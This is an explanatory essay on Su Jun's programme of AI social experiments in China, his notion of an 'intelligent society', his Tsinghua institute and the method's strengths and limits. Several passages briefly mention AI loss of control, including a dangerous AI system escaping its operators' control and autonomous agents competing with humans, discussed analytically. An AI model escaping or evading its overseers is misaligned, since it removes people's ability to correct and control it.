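# Su Jun on AI social experiments and China's approach to AI governance

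## Su Jun, his institute and the 2019 proposal

Su Jun (苏竣) is a professor at the School of Public Policy and Management of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Since 2019 he has argued that China should study how artificial intelligence (AI) affects people, organisations and society in real settings such as schools, hospitals and city governments, and should base its rules on the results. He calls such a study an AI social experiment (人工智能社会实验). His term for the society that takes shape as AI spreads is "intelligent society" (智能社会). China's science ministry included AI social experiments in its guidelines for local governments in 2019, the year he proposed them, and in 2021 the government launched a national programme under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator.

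### A career in science policy

Su came to AI from science and technology policy, the study of how governments should fund and direct research and help bring new technologies into use. He earned his doctorate at Xi'an Jiaotong University and was later a visiting scholar at the Harvard Kennedy School. He worked there under the American policy scholar Lewis Branscomb, according to *SU Jun*, an undated official biography from Tsinghua University. The same biography lists books he co-wrote on basic research in universities and on Chinese university spin-off companies, a catalogue of Chinese science policy from 1949 to 2010, and a 2004 award for his part in the research behind the national science plan for 2006 to 2020. He also chaired the Chinese side of a series of Harvard–Tsinghua workshops on low-carbon development. His best-known book from this period is a textbook, 公共科技政策导论 (*Public Policy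 for Science and Technology: An Introduction*), which many Chinese universities use in graduate courses. A second edition came out in 2021.

Tsinghua University's *Su Jun* (2020), a profile dated 20 May, lists his research interests as science and technology policy, policy analysis, energy innovation and global governance theory. The list does not include AI, although Su had by then been campaigning for AI social experiments for a year. The university's faculty page likewise lists him under science policy and public policy.

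He talks about AI in terms drawn from the older field. At a United Nations meeting in June 2025, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Launch / Award Event #52 Intelligent Society Development & Governance Research* (2025), he divided innovation into four stages, which he abbreviates to R&3D: basic research, the development of generic technology, demonstration, and deployment. For someone who thinks in these stages, demonstration is the obvious time to look at social effects, since the technology is already in use but not yet widespread.

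### Pilots, comparison groups and the drawing of lots

Chinese governments have long tried policies out locally, in policy pilots (试点), before adopting them nationwide. A ministry lets a few cities or counties go first, watches what happens, and then extends, amends or drops the policy. In a typical example, the science ministry's guidelines instruct AI pilot zones to go first and to produce experience that other places can copy, as excerpted in the newsletter *智慧教育资讯* (2022), from 教育部教育信息化战略研究基地(北京), a research base of the education ministry. A pilot is a good way to learn whether officials can get a policy to work at all, but a much poorer way to learn what the policy caused.

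Suppose a city installs an AI tutor in twenty schools and average marks there rise from 70 to 76 in a year. The tutor may have caused the rise, but so may an easier exam or a new textbook. A comparison group of twenty schools without the tutor gives an idea of what would have happened anyway. If marks in those schools rose from 70 to 74, the tutor's estimated effect is (76 − 70) − (74 − 70) = 2 points. Even that estimate is doubtful if the city gave the tutor to the schools with the keenest head teachers, because keen heads may raise marks with or without it. Researchers can avoid this problem through random assignment, drawing lots among all forty schools to decide which get the tutor. Keen heads, rich parents and anything else that might matter, including things nobody thought to measure, then tend to be spread evenly between the two groups. Chance can still make the groups unequal, but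 large differences become less likely as more schools take part, and statistical tests estimate how large a gap in marks chance alone would plausibly produce.

Tong Lili writes about experiments in education in the same issue of the 教育部教育信息化战略研究基地(北京) newsletter. She credits the statistician Ronald Fisher with the three elements that make an experiment trustworthy: randomisation, repetition and control over the intervention.

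A pilot can also be an experiment if a ministry draws lots to decide where it takes place. Officials usually choose places that are willing and well run instead, and what works there may fail elsewhere. The science ministry's guidelines list policy trials and social experiments separately, so the ministry evidently saw some difference between them. Yet the social experiments they describe consist of continuous observation, scientific recording and analysis over a long period, which a zone could carry out without any comparison schools.

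### The call of spring 2019

*智能社会研究* (roughly, *Studies of the Intelligent Society*), a later book from Tsinghua's university press, dates the earliest event in the story, a public appeal, to spring 2019, when one of the book's authors brought together nine other scholars to urge the country to carry out AI social experiments and explore a Chinese road to governing an intelligent society. The passage doesn't name the organiser, but it was almost certainly Su. The book describes a 2023 volume by Su and Huang Cui, a professor of public administration at Zhejiang University, as the work of its own authors, and the wording of the appeal matches the title of an article Su published in 2021 character for character.

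According to *智能社会研究*, this was also the first formal statement of the concept of an intelligent society. That is true only in a narrow sense, and the case for calling the method new is stronger. The State Council had already made "building an intelligent society" a task in its national AI plan of July 2017. The book acknowledges this in a footnote, but says that earlier texts mostly meant using smart technology to run society, whereas Su means a new form of society.

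Su and Huang presented the proposal to a wider public in *Guangming Daily*, a national newspaper, on 26 December 2019. They called for long-running experiments that would cover many areas of life and draw on many disciplines. They wanted to start at once because AI had only begun to spread, and habits and interests had not yet become fixed around it. They argued that a study could start small and detect problems without disrupting society on a large scale. According to the article, which 教育部教育信息化战略研究基地(北京) reprinted in 2022, scholars at Tsinghua, Zhejiang and other universities were the first to suggest such experiments to the government, and more than 100 academics had just met at Tsinghua for the first national conference on AI social experiments.

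By then, the science ministry's guidelines of August 2019 had made social experiments one of the tasks of its AI pilot zones. At the end of October, Li Meng, a vice-minister, listed six cities that already had a zone: Beijing, Shanghai, Tianjin, Shenzhen, Hangzhou and Hefei. Each was to host technology demonstrations, policy trials and social experiments, as the news site 环球网 reported in *2019北京智源大会在京开幕* (2019).

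The account that the scholars persuaded the ministry comes from the scholars themselves. It fits the order of events, but the leadership was already somewhat receptive. In October 2018 Xi Jinping had told the Politburo that China should bring several disciplines together to study the legal, ethical and social problems of AI. The leadership lacked a way to do this, and Su and his colleagues offered one within about six months.

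The proposal soon led to an official role for Su. In August 2020 he spoke in Tianjin as leader of the overall expert group for the national AI social experiments, according to Nankai University's *Expert Seminar on Tianjin Artificial Intelligence Experimental Area Social Experiment* (2020). At the same seminar Gong Ke, then president of the World Federation of Engineering Organizations, insisted that the work should count as scientific experiment and follow a scientific plan. He also wanted it combined with technical and policy experiments. This is difficult because officials may want to adjust a policy trial as it runs, while an experiment generally requires them to leave the arrangement alone until the results are in.

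### The institute and the regulator

Tsinghua founded its Institute for Intelligent Society Governance (智能社会治理研究院) in 2019. The date comes from *智能社会研究* and from Guo Xunhua, vice chair of the university council, in the 2025 Digital Watch transcript. ICANNWiki's *Institute for Intelligent Society Governance (Tsinghua University)* gives 2021, but the university is the better authority on its own institute. The co-chairs of the academic advisory committee are Gu Binglin, a scientist and former president of Tsinghua, and Andrew Yao (姚期智), a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, the field's highest honour.

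At the launch, Xiang Botao, a deputy Party secretary of the university, said he expected the institute to promote experimental work on the new mechanisms and problems of an intelligent society. He also expected it to help China modernise its governance and take a global lead, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua launches Institute for Intelligent Society Governance*. The institute has therefore had a national mission as well as an academic one from the start. It also teaches a course on the subject that is open to every graduate student at the university.

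Su heads the institute. A 2022 programme of the Internet Governance Forum, an annual United Nations meeting on internet policy, lists him as the institute's dean. He holds several other posts at Tsinghua, whose English names vary from page to page. His *Guangming Daily* byline of December 2019 gives his title as director of the university's Think Tank Center, although five months later Tsinghua still described that centre as "in preparation". The 2020 profile also lists him as director of the Center for Science, Technology and Education Policy and vice director of the China Institute for Science and Technology Policy. In April 2024 he was still director of the think-tank centre, which was evidently no longer in preparation.

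The institute works closely with the CAC, whose programme now includes 92 experiment bases. The two have also appeared together abroad. *智能社会研究* says that the United Nations held events on the intelligent society at four successive Internet Governance Forums from 2022 and invited the authors' team to organise them. This makes the UN's interest sound more spontaneous than it was. According to the Internet Governance Forum, a bureau of the CAC organised the 2022 session, and Su's institute and his science-policy centre hosted it. But the panel included outsiders, among them John Hopcroft, an American Turing Award winner, and Simon Marvin, who studies cities at the University of Sheffield.

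The proposal for the 2023 Internet Governance Forum session, *Intelligent Society Governance Based on Experimentalism*, invited participants from different countries to compare their AI policy pilots and ask how such trials could better serve the public interest. In 2024, Su Jun's Tsinghua colleague Zhang Fang moderated the forum's *Launch of 2024 White Paper on Intelligent Society Governance*. The 2025 session was a half-hour book launch.

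### The partnership with Range

The co-author of the book launched in 2025 came from industry. Range Group operates data centres and sells computing power to AI companies. Its representative at the session, Zhou Chaolan, called it one of the largest private data-centre operators in China. In 2023 the company and Tsinghua University set up a joint institute to study the intelligent society. According to the university's *Joint Institute for Intelligent Society* (2024), the institute is part of Su's school, with Su as president and a team of more than 30 scholars, postdoctoral fellows and doctoral students, some of them from computer science, automation and electronics.

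Zhou told the 2025 session that the partnership had already produced one book, *Intelligent Society Development and Governance Research*. The new book, *The China Stories of Intelligent Society Development and Governance*, which she wrote with Su, contains ten case studies. She also announced a Range fund at Tsinghua to reward teachers and students who do good work in the field, but did not say how large it would be.

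Range, which sells computing power, helps fund this research and write it up, and it earns more when more people use AI. In the Digital Watch transcript, Su introduced the ten cases as stories of how AI supports grassroots innovation and improves well-being. Readers would trust ten successes more if someone without a stake in the business had picked them, or if a few failures were included, though Range's involvement doesn't make the cases false. The joint institute's stated aims are also in tension, since it wants both to develop standards for judging the social effects of AI and to "accelerate the development and responsible deployment" of general AI. Su's original proposal doesn't have this problem, because he made it four years before Range became involved.

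### His writings on AI

Most of Su's work on AI is in Chinese. The Tsinghua book 智能社会研究 is easy to confuse with a journal of the same name, known in English as the *Journal of Intelligent Society*. Harbin Engineering University, not Su's institute, sponsors the journal under the supervision of the industry ministry, according to Journal of Intelligent Society's *About Journal*. The first issue came out on 10 November 2022, according to Journal of Intelligent Society's *Current Issue* (2024), and Su wrote for it.

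His main publications on the subject, in order, are these:

- **2019:** the *Guangming Daily* article with Huang Cui, which put the case for AI social experiments to the general public.
- **2021:** 开展人工智能社会实验 探索智能社会治理中国道路, a two-page statement of the programme in the journal 中国行政管理 (*Chinese Public Administration*).
- **2022:** 基于社会实验的循证式智能社会治理研究, in the *Journal of Intelligent Society*, on governing by evidence from social experiments.
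- **2023:** 社会实验理论与方法评介, a book with Huang Cui on the theory and methods of social experiments in general.
- **2025:** 迈向智能社会 ("Towards an Intelligent Society"), an article with Wei Yuming on the features of the new society and what they demand of government.
- **2025 or later:** the book *智能社会研究*, whose opening chapter shares its title with the 2025 article and draws on it repeatedly.

That chapter also cites the old science-policy textbook when it predicts that the command-and-control instruments bureaucracies usually rely on will stop working in an intelligent society.

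## What Su Jun means by an intelligent society, and what he fears from AI

Su Jun uses "intelligent society" to mean a stage of history, like agricultural or industrial society. *智能社会研究*, which he co-wrote, defines it as a new form of society in which people use intelligent technologies widely, "carbon-based" intelligence (human beings) and "silicon-based" intelligence (machines) develop together, and social life as a whole becomes highly intelligent. Any country where most people have smartphones would already meet the first condition, so the definition depends mostly on the idea that machines take part in society alongside people.

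Su and Huang Cui had already written in their 2019 *Guangming Daily* article that society used to consist of people and machines, and would come to consist of people, intelligent machines and ordinary machines. They distinguished intelligent machines from ordinary ones by their ability to think and make decisions, which in their view separates humans from animals and made civilisation possible.

### Digital, smart and intelligent

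A digital society is an earlier stage in this scheme. Digitisation turns things into data, networking connects the data, and the intelligent stage begins when machines analyse the data and make decisions on their own. For example, a hospital goes digital when it scans its paper records and becomes networked when it shares them with other hospitals. It reaches the intelligent stage, the one that interests Su, when a model uses the records to decide which patients a doctor sees first.

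The contrast with "smart society" (智慧社会) is less convincing. *智能社会研究* traces that term to IBM's "smart planet" campaign of November 2008, which also gave rise to the smart city. Su and his co-authors argue that both characters in 智慧 mean cleverness, whereas 智能 combines 智, a capacity for thought independent of human minds, with 能, the power to enable. This reads a great deal into 能, since 智能 is also the everyday Chinese word for "intelligence", as in 人工智能 (AI), and few speakers would hear "enabling" in it.

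The distinction makes more sense as a point about what governments should do. In the abstract of their 2025 article, Su and Wei Yuming call for a move from "intelligent social governance" to "intelligent society governance", two phrases that differ in Chinese only in the position of the particle 的. A city that runs its traffic lights with AI is doing the first. To do the second, it would also have to find out how AI affects its taxi drivers and decide how to respond.

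### Knowledge, trust and authority

Su thinks the new stage should have its own name because AI disrupts how societies produce knowledge, trust and authority. Until recently, only people wrote textbooks, taught from them and corrected them. Generative AI, which produces text and images from patterns in its training data, ends that monopoly and changes how people pass on and check knowledge. A pupil who asks a chatbot about the causes of a war gets an answer with no author or publisher to hold responsible.

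*智能社会研究* says that trust changes because chatbots converse so much like people that the line between human and machine blurs. Su and his co-authors expect "new uncertainty" in social relations, but they don't say whether trust will rise or fall. People may trust machines too readily, or they may stop trusting strangers online because any of them could be a machine. A government would need quite different remedies for these two problems.

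Su and his co-authors' most political claim is that AI may become an authority on what is true by manipulating information, steering public opinion or even intervening in decisions. They write that it may then influence people's ideology and challenge the existing system of government. That would worry most governments, but it is especially sensitive in China, where the CAC's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms require platforms to give prominence to content in line with mainstream values.

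Su and his co-authors support all this with plausible mechanisms rather than measurements. He repeated the three claims at a Tsinghua forum on 17 October 2026, where he called the intelligent society a "new world" that humanity had never reached, as the news site 光明网 reported in *第五届智能社会发展与治理论坛举办 聚焦人工智能社会治理* (2026).

### The five features

Su expects the change to take five forms in daily life. The first is abundant information (信息充裕). Collecting, storing and spreading information now costs very little, so people have far more of it than they can absorb, and algorithms choose what they see. Someone who watches a few videos on one side of a dispute gets more of the same. Su calls the result an information cocoon and blames it for driving groups further apart. False statements by AI systems add to the confusion.

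Instant feedback (即时反馈) is the pleasure of an immediate response, such as a "like" seconds after posting a photograph. *智能社会研究* explains that it stimulates the brain's reward circuits and that fragments of experience crowd out sustained thought. Su and his co-authors also suggest that people will come to prefer loose, immediately satisfying relationships to stable ones based on contract, and that society may become collectively less rational.

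They class changes in what people believe and value as reshaped cognition (认知重塑). Their clearest example is copyright. The law assumes a human author, so a machine-made picture raises the question of who, if anyone, owns it. They also argue that the rules of physical space no longer hold online, and that new ethical norms will develop there.

Loosened organisations (组织解构) are easiest to see in the gig economy. Earlier generations of Chinese factory workers belonged to work units (单位), which connected them to society and monitored their behaviour. Couriers who take orders from a delivery app have more freedom but often much weaker social insurance.

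The last feature, 边缘激荡 (literally "turbulence at the margins"), is new power for people who had little of it. Su explains it by the long-tail effect, a retailing term for how many products that each sell a few copies can together outsell the hits. Scattered people with a shared grievance can likewise find one another online and become a force that established elites have to reckon with. Su seems ambivalent about this. In his June 2025 speech at the UN's Internet Governance Forum, he said that weak voices gather online and gain "newfound influence", according to the Digital Watch transcript, which sounds welcome. By October 2026, he had put "long-tail power" on his list of ten major problems.

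Su and his co-authors write that in a flatter, networked society, power comes from the size of a node instead of rank, and that a company holding crucial data or algorithms can outweigh bodies that formally stand above it. Platforms can therefore concentrate power even as society becomes flatter. An online platform may let a million people speak while its owner controls which of them reach an audience.

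The five features fit Su's definition rather badly. He says an intelligent society differs from a networked one because its machines make their own decisions, but information cocoons, instant "likes", gig work and online mobilisation all came with social media and smartphones, before generative AI. Only AI systems' false statements and the ownership of machine-made works clearly depend on the newer technology. The list describes China's online life well, but it covers little of what happens when AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, become common.

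### Loss of control and the remaking of society

In 2019, Su and Huang divided people's fears about AI into two kinds. One was that humans would lose control of the technology, and that robots able to make decisions would then enslave or exterminate humanity. They quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking, who thought AI might be the last great event in human history, and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, who considered it more dangerous than nuclear weapons. They also mentioned the Chinese film *The Wandering Earth*, in which an astronaut suspects a space station's control system of defecting.

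The other fear was that AI would remake the structure and order of society. Su and Huang cited the investor Kai-Fu Lee, who saw the real threat in how AI affects the meaning of work and how wealth is created and distributed. Machines could take jobs in industries from manufacturing to services while the gains went to a few people. Su and Huang also saw a hopeful side, in which AI might overturn the principle that those who do not work shall not eat, and people might live well without working.

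Su and Huang give the two fears roughly equal space when they introduce them, but not afterwards. In a separate list of dangers to avoid, loss of control comes last, after mass unemployment, a wider gap between rich and poor, a wider digital divide and a stagnant cultural life. They then merge the two fears, concluding that the harm AI does is ultimately a shock to a humane civilisation that took centuries to build, and that the cure is more research in the humanities and social sciences. Such research can show how AI affects workers and families, but it is much less useful for finding out whether a powerful system will obey its operators, which depends heavily on how engineers train and test it. Su and Huang do ask for closer attention to ethics from the research stage onwards, which might help, but they give developers no specific tests or limits.

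AI had become far more capable by the time of *智能社会研究*, and the book opens with correspondingly grave warnings. Su and his co-authors write that AI may transform the nature of war and raise the risk of nuclear war, citing a book by Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher. They mention this in part of one sentence in the opening chapter's first paragraph and do not return to it when the chapter discusses risk.

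Su and his co-authors give more attention to AI agents, which they write in the same chapter may, after training, gain considerable autonomy and even the strength to compete with humans. They predict new kinds of organisation and community in which agents play an important part, and conclude that society may have to redefine the rights, duties and ethical rules of everyone involved. They treat the agent as a new kind of member whose status needs settling, and do not discuss how to keep agents in check. When they promise to keep risk controllable, they mean preventing misuse through norms and safety mechanisms.

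The 2025 article follows the same pattern. Su and Wei consider AI as an "independent entity", and the dangers they list in the abstract are clashes of values, economic disorder, a society too complex to manage, confused thinking and soaring energy use. Su's ten problems of October 2026, as 光明网 reported them, include information cocoons, opinion manipulation, internet addiction, jobs and "machine mind" (机器心智). The list doesn't name loss of control or any other catastrophe, though loss of control could perhaps come under "machine mind". At the same forum Li Meng, the former vice-minister of science, observed that AI was becoming something that acts on its own.

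Su's framework has room for catastrophic risk, since one of the three fields of research he proposes is the nature of AI itself, including whether it can be an agent in its own right. In practice he mostly uses catastrophe as a reason to take the subject seriously before he turns to jobs, opinion and social order. That is defensible for a scholar of public policy, and those problems are already here. But for risk in general, *智能社会研究* proposes monitoring benefits and harms in real time, across seven areas that include social order, the environment and human safety, and then adjusting. This works for harms that build up slowly and that a government can reverse, but after a nuclear war it would be too late to adjust.

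Su's claim about authority could connect the two fears, though he does not develop the link. If officials, doctors and teachers come to defer to AI on one decision after another, people could lose control without any robot rebelling. Social scientists would be well placed to notice such a loss of control early.

### Risk-taking, safety and "humanistic warmth"

Su and Huang concluded from this in 2019 that China should balance "risk-taking" institutions led by the market with "safety-oriented" institutions led by the concerns of society and the humanities. They thought China needed both because it had nearly 1.4 billion people, an economy in transition and enormous demand for AI. They proposed to keep the balance by assessing AI's effects as social problems appeared, then revising the standards for data, responsibility for algorithms and the technology itself. They did not say how much risk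 would be too much, or who would decide when the two kinds of institutions disagreed.

In *智能社会研究*, Su and his co-authors still want to balance risk and benefit, but they now look for governance that serves the public interest as far as possible without affecting the overall pace of AI development. They treat that pace as fixed, so safety has to fit within it. A regulator working on these terms could ban a particular use of AI or make a company redesign a product, but it could hardly slow the field as a whole, even if the evidence supported doing so.

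Su has also grown more doubtful about international agreements, or at least about declarations. The 2019 article called for worldwide coordination, standards and rules because the effects of AI would cross borders. It predicted that the major powers would soon build a mechanism to govern AI. It also urged China to lead the world in AI, an ambition that may make rivals less willing to accept common limits. Six years later, Su and his co-authors complained that the "declarations", "consensuses" and "initiatives" of established experts had little binding force. In his June 2025 speech, Su asked only for exchange and cooperation on AI's social impact.

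Su wants an intelligent society to have "humanistic warmth" (人文温度). He and Huang worried that letting machines make decisions in place of people would favor efficiency and neglect ethics, feeling and culture. A warm society would be productive, but also have a rich cultural life, fair institutions and care for its members. By that standard, a hospital whose AI booking system halves the waiting time has still failed if its older patients can no longer get an appointment. The Institute for Intelligent Society, which Tsinghua runs with Range, has adopted a "humanistic intelligent society" as its goal. This gives officials an aim besides growth, but doesn't specify how much efficiency they should give up for it.

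### "The one and only selection"

In a speech of a few minutes in June 2025, Su began with the gains in productivity, then turned to misinformation, polarisation and strained ethical boundaries. Given this uncertainty and risk, he said, "technology innovation is the one and only selection", according to Digital Watch's English transcript. Near the end he said that people "must not and shall not" become slaves of technology.

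Between the two statements he set out R&3D, his four stages of innovation. For an AI system that reads X-rays, basic research would cover how computers recognise images. The development of generic technology would produce a medical-imaging model that many companies could build on. Demonstration would put the system into use in a few hospitals, and deployment would extend it to the rest of the country.

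Taken literally, the remark about innovation contradicts much of what Su has written. If innovation were the only answer to risk, there would be no need for safety-oriented institutions to balance the market. In *智能社会研究*, he and his co-authors also call experimentalist governance, not innovation, the "only feasible way" through the uncertainty. Under this approach, society acts, reviews the results and adjusts.

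A more charitable reading is that Su counts the study of social effects as part of innovation. Right after discussing R&3D, he said that China's many uses of AI let researchers assess social acceptance, explore how people relate to technology and work out how to preserve human dignity. On this reading, a society learns during the demonstration stage whether a technology is enslaving its users. Su may also have meant only that China cannot opt out of AI, since "the only choice" is a stock phrase in Chinese speeches.

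Even on the kinder reading, Su named no result at the demonstration stage that would keep a technology from being deployed. The sequence also suits X-ray software, which hospitals can try out one at a time, better than a chatbot, which a company can release to millions of people in a day. With a chatbot, demonstration and deployment can happen at the same time, so researchers who wait for the demonstration stage will be studying a society that has already changed.

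## AI social experiments: the method and the argument for it

In a 2019 *Guangming Daily* article (reprinted in the Educational Informatization Strategy Research Base's *Smart Education Newsletter*, 2022), Su Jun and Huang Cui define a social experiment as research on people and organisations in real settings. Such research uses situations "close to an ideal experiment" that arise from social or political processes or from changes in technology. In an AI social experiment, that change is the arrival of AI.

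An ideal experiment would follow the same pupils through the same year twice, once with an AI tutor and once without. The nearest substitute is a comparison group, which researchers can create by drawing lots. Su and Huang's definition also allows comparison groups that events have created. For example, Huang Difang and co-authors (2025), in 人工智能能改善性别平等吗 ("Can AI Improve Gender Equality?"), studied a male-dominated board game in which AI trainers had replaced some human teachers. Boys and girls both learned better after the change, and the gap between them narrowed.

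The definition doesn't specify how close to ideal a situation has to be. Suppose a city gives every school an AI tutor on the same day, leaving no school for comparison, and scholars only keep records. In October 2019, Li Meng, the vice-minister of science, described AI social experiments as long-term social observation, which would cover this city. Su and his co-authors make a stronger claim in *智能社会研究*, that social experiments help researchers draw robust conclusions about causes.

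### Long, wide and across disciplines

Su and Huang call for long experiments that draw on several disciplines. Both features matter because people adapt. A doctor may check every suggestion an AI system makes in the first month and hardly any by the third year. A study might need a psychologist to explain why the doctor stopped checking, as well as a computer scientist to explain the system's mistakes.

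The science ministry's 2019 guidelines call for research on individuals, organisations and society. For an AI system that reads X-rays, researchers might study whether young doctors still learn to read the images themselves (individuals), who in the hospital is responsible for a missed tumour (organisations), and whether rural patients stop travelling to big cities for a diagnosis (society).

Good comparisons are harder to find at each higher level, because China has many millions of patients but only a few hundred cities. Studying more people in the same place adds less information than studying more places, because people in the same place have a lot in common. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of people by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number in each place and ρ is the share of the variation that lies between places. With 40 schools of 100 pupils each and ρ = 0.2, the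 4,000 pupils provide about as much information as 4,000 / 20.8 ≈ 192 unrelated ones. A study of four cities can therefore provide little evidence about how AI affects a city, even if it involves millions of people.

Su and Huang's main precedent is the Hawthorne studies of about a century ago, in which researchers changed working conditions at an American factory and watched how the workers responded. Su and Huang present these as research on how industrial society affected people's minds and behaviour. The studies gave their name to the Hawthorne effect, the tendency of people to behave differently because someone is studying them. A reviewer in the *Smart Education Newsletter* raises this problem with a Korean study of a new teaching method, which a television crew had filmed throughout. The reviewer also doubts the study's conclusions because it had no control group.

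*智能社会研究* traces social experiments to the pragmatism of the American philosopher John Dewey. Xu (2026) explains in *Experimentalist Governance* that pragmatists judge an idea by whether it solves a real problem. Experimenting in this sense means trying a solution, looking at the consequences and trying again, with no need for a comparison group. Su combines this tradition with modern research into causes, which explains much of the vagueness in his definition.

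### Laboratories, pilots and simulated people

In a laboratory, researchers can seat students at identical computers, give half of them a chatbot and compare their essays an hour later. But the researchers learn much less about what the same students do at home with a deadline and nobody watching. In a social experiment, researchers give up some control to study how people behave in real life. A policy pilot also takes place in real life, but it mainly tests whether officials can make a policy work.

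Simulation gives researchers almost complete control because the participants are software. Piao, Yan and colleagues at Tsinghua built AgentSociety, a simulated society of more than ten thousand AI agents, and used it to study opinion polarisation, a universal basic income and the effects of a hurricane. The *AgentSociety* paper lists as a co-author a "Jun Su" of Tsinghua, who is very probably Su Jun.

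The team released a new version, AgentSociety², in June 2026. It adds AI "social scientists" that search the literature, propose hypotheses, design and run experiments, and help write up the results. Human researchers can revise the hypotheses and settings, and they interpret the findings. The experiment's subjects are "silicon participants". To find out whether recommendation algorithms create information cocoons, a researcher would write rules for which posts the participants see and how they choose among them, according to NetEase's *清华团队推出「硅基社会实验室」AgentSociety²* (2026). The researcher could then rerun the same society under different rules, which nobody can do with a real one.

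Silicon participants may not react as people would, though there is some evidence that they often do. A team under Li Ning, a management scholar at Tsinghua, found that language models reproduce the results of many psychology and management experiments with high consistency, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua pioneers a paradigm in AI-driven social sciences study*. But those experiments asked people to respond to written scenarios, the kind of task that suits a language model best, so the finding is weak evidence that models can predict how a teacher will behave after two years with an AI tutor. Simulation is more useful for deciding which experiments to run on real people than for replacing them.

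### Three cases

Su and Huang's definition is best tested on studies they did not run, such as an American trial of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I. This course combines ordinary lessons with software that adapts to each pupil. John Pane of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and his colleagues matched 73 high schools and 74 middle schools in seven states into similar pairs. They then randomly chose one school in each pair to use the course, while the other kept its old one. The official summary, IES's *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra One Implemented at Scale*, counts only 54 high schools and 68 middle schools in five states but reports the same results.

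In the first year, the course made no significant difference to test scores. In the second, high schools that used it scored about 0.2 standard deviations higher, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to the 58th. The gain in middle schools was similar but could have been due to chance. The US government's What Works Clearinghouse, in *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I at scale [High school]* (2016), gave the high-school trial its top rating for research design.

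Different pupils took the course each year, so the improvement didn't come from a second year of practice. Perhaps the teachers needed a year to get used to it. They don't seem to have followed the designers' plan more closely, since software logs show that pupils often moved on before mastering a topic, and did so more in the second year. A one-year study would have made the course look useless, which supports Su's demand for long experiments. The *Smart Education Newsletter* considers even two years too short and points out that the trial ignored wider effects on society.

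Tong Lili's test of 100 education apps, described in the same newsletter, was a much looser experiment. According to its title, it was meant to explore whether the apps lighten pupils' workload and make learning more efficient. For three months, users at a primary school in Guangzhou and a middle school in Xiong'an tried the apps while professional testers checked the software. They scored each app on 18 points covering logic, performance under load and interface. Tong found that some companies protected personal data poorly and that apps still crashed, but that advertising had fallen since the first half of the year.

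Those findings are useful, and a comparison group isn't needed to discover that an app leaks data. But Tong didn't compare groups of pupils who used the apps with groups who didn't, so the test can't show whether the apps saved anyone time or helped anyone learn. It was a product inspection, and it doesn't meet Tong's own description of the method, which calls for control and comparison.

East China Normal University in Shanghai calls its "AI as the First Author" project the world's first large social experiment of its kind. In September 2025 the university invited papers on education in which AI had to be the first author, with humans as collaborators and gatekeepers. It received 724 valid entries in half a year. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Turing Test*, call the project a "quasi-field experiment". They found AI good at suggesting ideas, processing information and polishing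 text, but prone to inventing references and producing hollow arguments.

Every entry had to put AI first, so the contest produced no human-led papers for comparison. It also attracted people who wanted to write with AI. The contest shows how such people use the technology and where it fails them, but it offers little support for the finding that efficient use of AI significantly increases a paper's academic contribution. Zhang and colleagues describe a scoring scheme in which judges could award up to 18 points for efficient use of AI and 20 for academic contribution, and a judge who liked a paper might well have scored it highly on both.

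Hu and Wang (2026), in *Accelerating the Exploration of New Research Paradigms in the Age of Intelligence*, say the project reached "clear conclusions". To reach a clear conclusion about the effect of AI, the organisers could have chosen at random which volunteers wrote with AI in the lead and hidden from the judges who they were.

Su and Huang's definition clearly covers the algebra trial and probably excludes the app test, which mostly examined software. It is unclear whether it covers the Shanghai case, because "close to an ideal experiment" has no fixed meaning. The definition would be more useful if it required a comparison group for any claim about causes and classified everything else as observation.

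### Four premises

Su and Huang's argument for AI social experiments depends on four premises. They state the first two more or less openly and take the others for granted:

1. Nobody can predict AI's effects on society from the technology alone.
2. Researchers can see these effects early, in small settings, before habits and interests become fixed.
3. What researchers see there holds more widely.
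4. The findings reach rule-makers in time.

The algebra trial is good evidence that prediction is hard. No engineer could have told from the software that it would make no difference in one year and help high-school pupils in the next. Some effects are easier to foresee. Tong's testers, for example, found poor data protection by examining the apps. Prediction is hardest where the effect depends on how people respond.

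The case for starting early is also strong. In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma: while a technology is new, society can still change it but doesn't know its effects, and once the effects are clear, change is difficult and expensive. To avoid this, Su and Huang propose learning from the first places that use AI while the rest of the country can still choose differently.

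It may already be too late to find places without chatbots. A school without an AI tutor makes a poor comparison if its pupils use a chatbot at home. Suppose using AI raises marks by 10 points, and 90% of pupils in the tutor schools use it, compared with 60% in the other schools. Average marks in the two groups will then differ by only (0.9 − 0.6) × 10 = 3 points. Su proposes starting at once and collecting data continuously, which at least preserves a record of how things were before. It would be better to compare two kinds of AI, such as a tutor that gives answers and one that gives only hints, though this is not Su's proposal. Few governments will remove chatbots from pupils' lives, so this comparison may be more useful anyway.

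Small experiments are bad at detecting rare harms. If 6,000 pupils use an AI tutor and none comes to serious harm, researchers can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 1 in 2,000. Among the 280 million pupils and students whom Tong counts in China, that could still mean 140,000 cases. Su and Huang reply that a small start keeps the damage small. This is true of bad teaching, but not of a dangerous AI system that escapes its operators' control, because it wouldn't stay in the pilot city. Su's defenders could add that governments should combine social experiments with safety tests before release and ban the most dangerous trials. That is sensible, but they would be conceding that social experiments can't deal with such dangers on their own.

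The most doubtful part of the argument is whether results from small experiments hold more widely. If 5% of job applicants use AI to improve their cover letters, they may get more interviews, but if everyone does, employers may stop reading cover letters. Su and Huang's demand for wide coverage helps a little, since a study of a whole city would detect more of these effects than a study of one office.

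A stronger remedy, again not Su's, is to randomize twice. Researchers first randomly choose whether 10%, 50% or 90% of the people in each town get the system, and then randomly choose which people. If the benefit shrinks as the share rises, they can warn the government before the whole country adopts the system. Even this design would miss effects on a national job market that all the towns share. Researchers can explore those effects with simulations, but the results remain guesses until someone checks them against real events.

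Results may also not hold elsewhere if the experiment's sites are unusual. Xu warns that experiments confined to leading companies or particular groups will miss small firms and disadvantaged people. Choosing sites at random from a full list would help, if officials can persuade reluctant places to take part.

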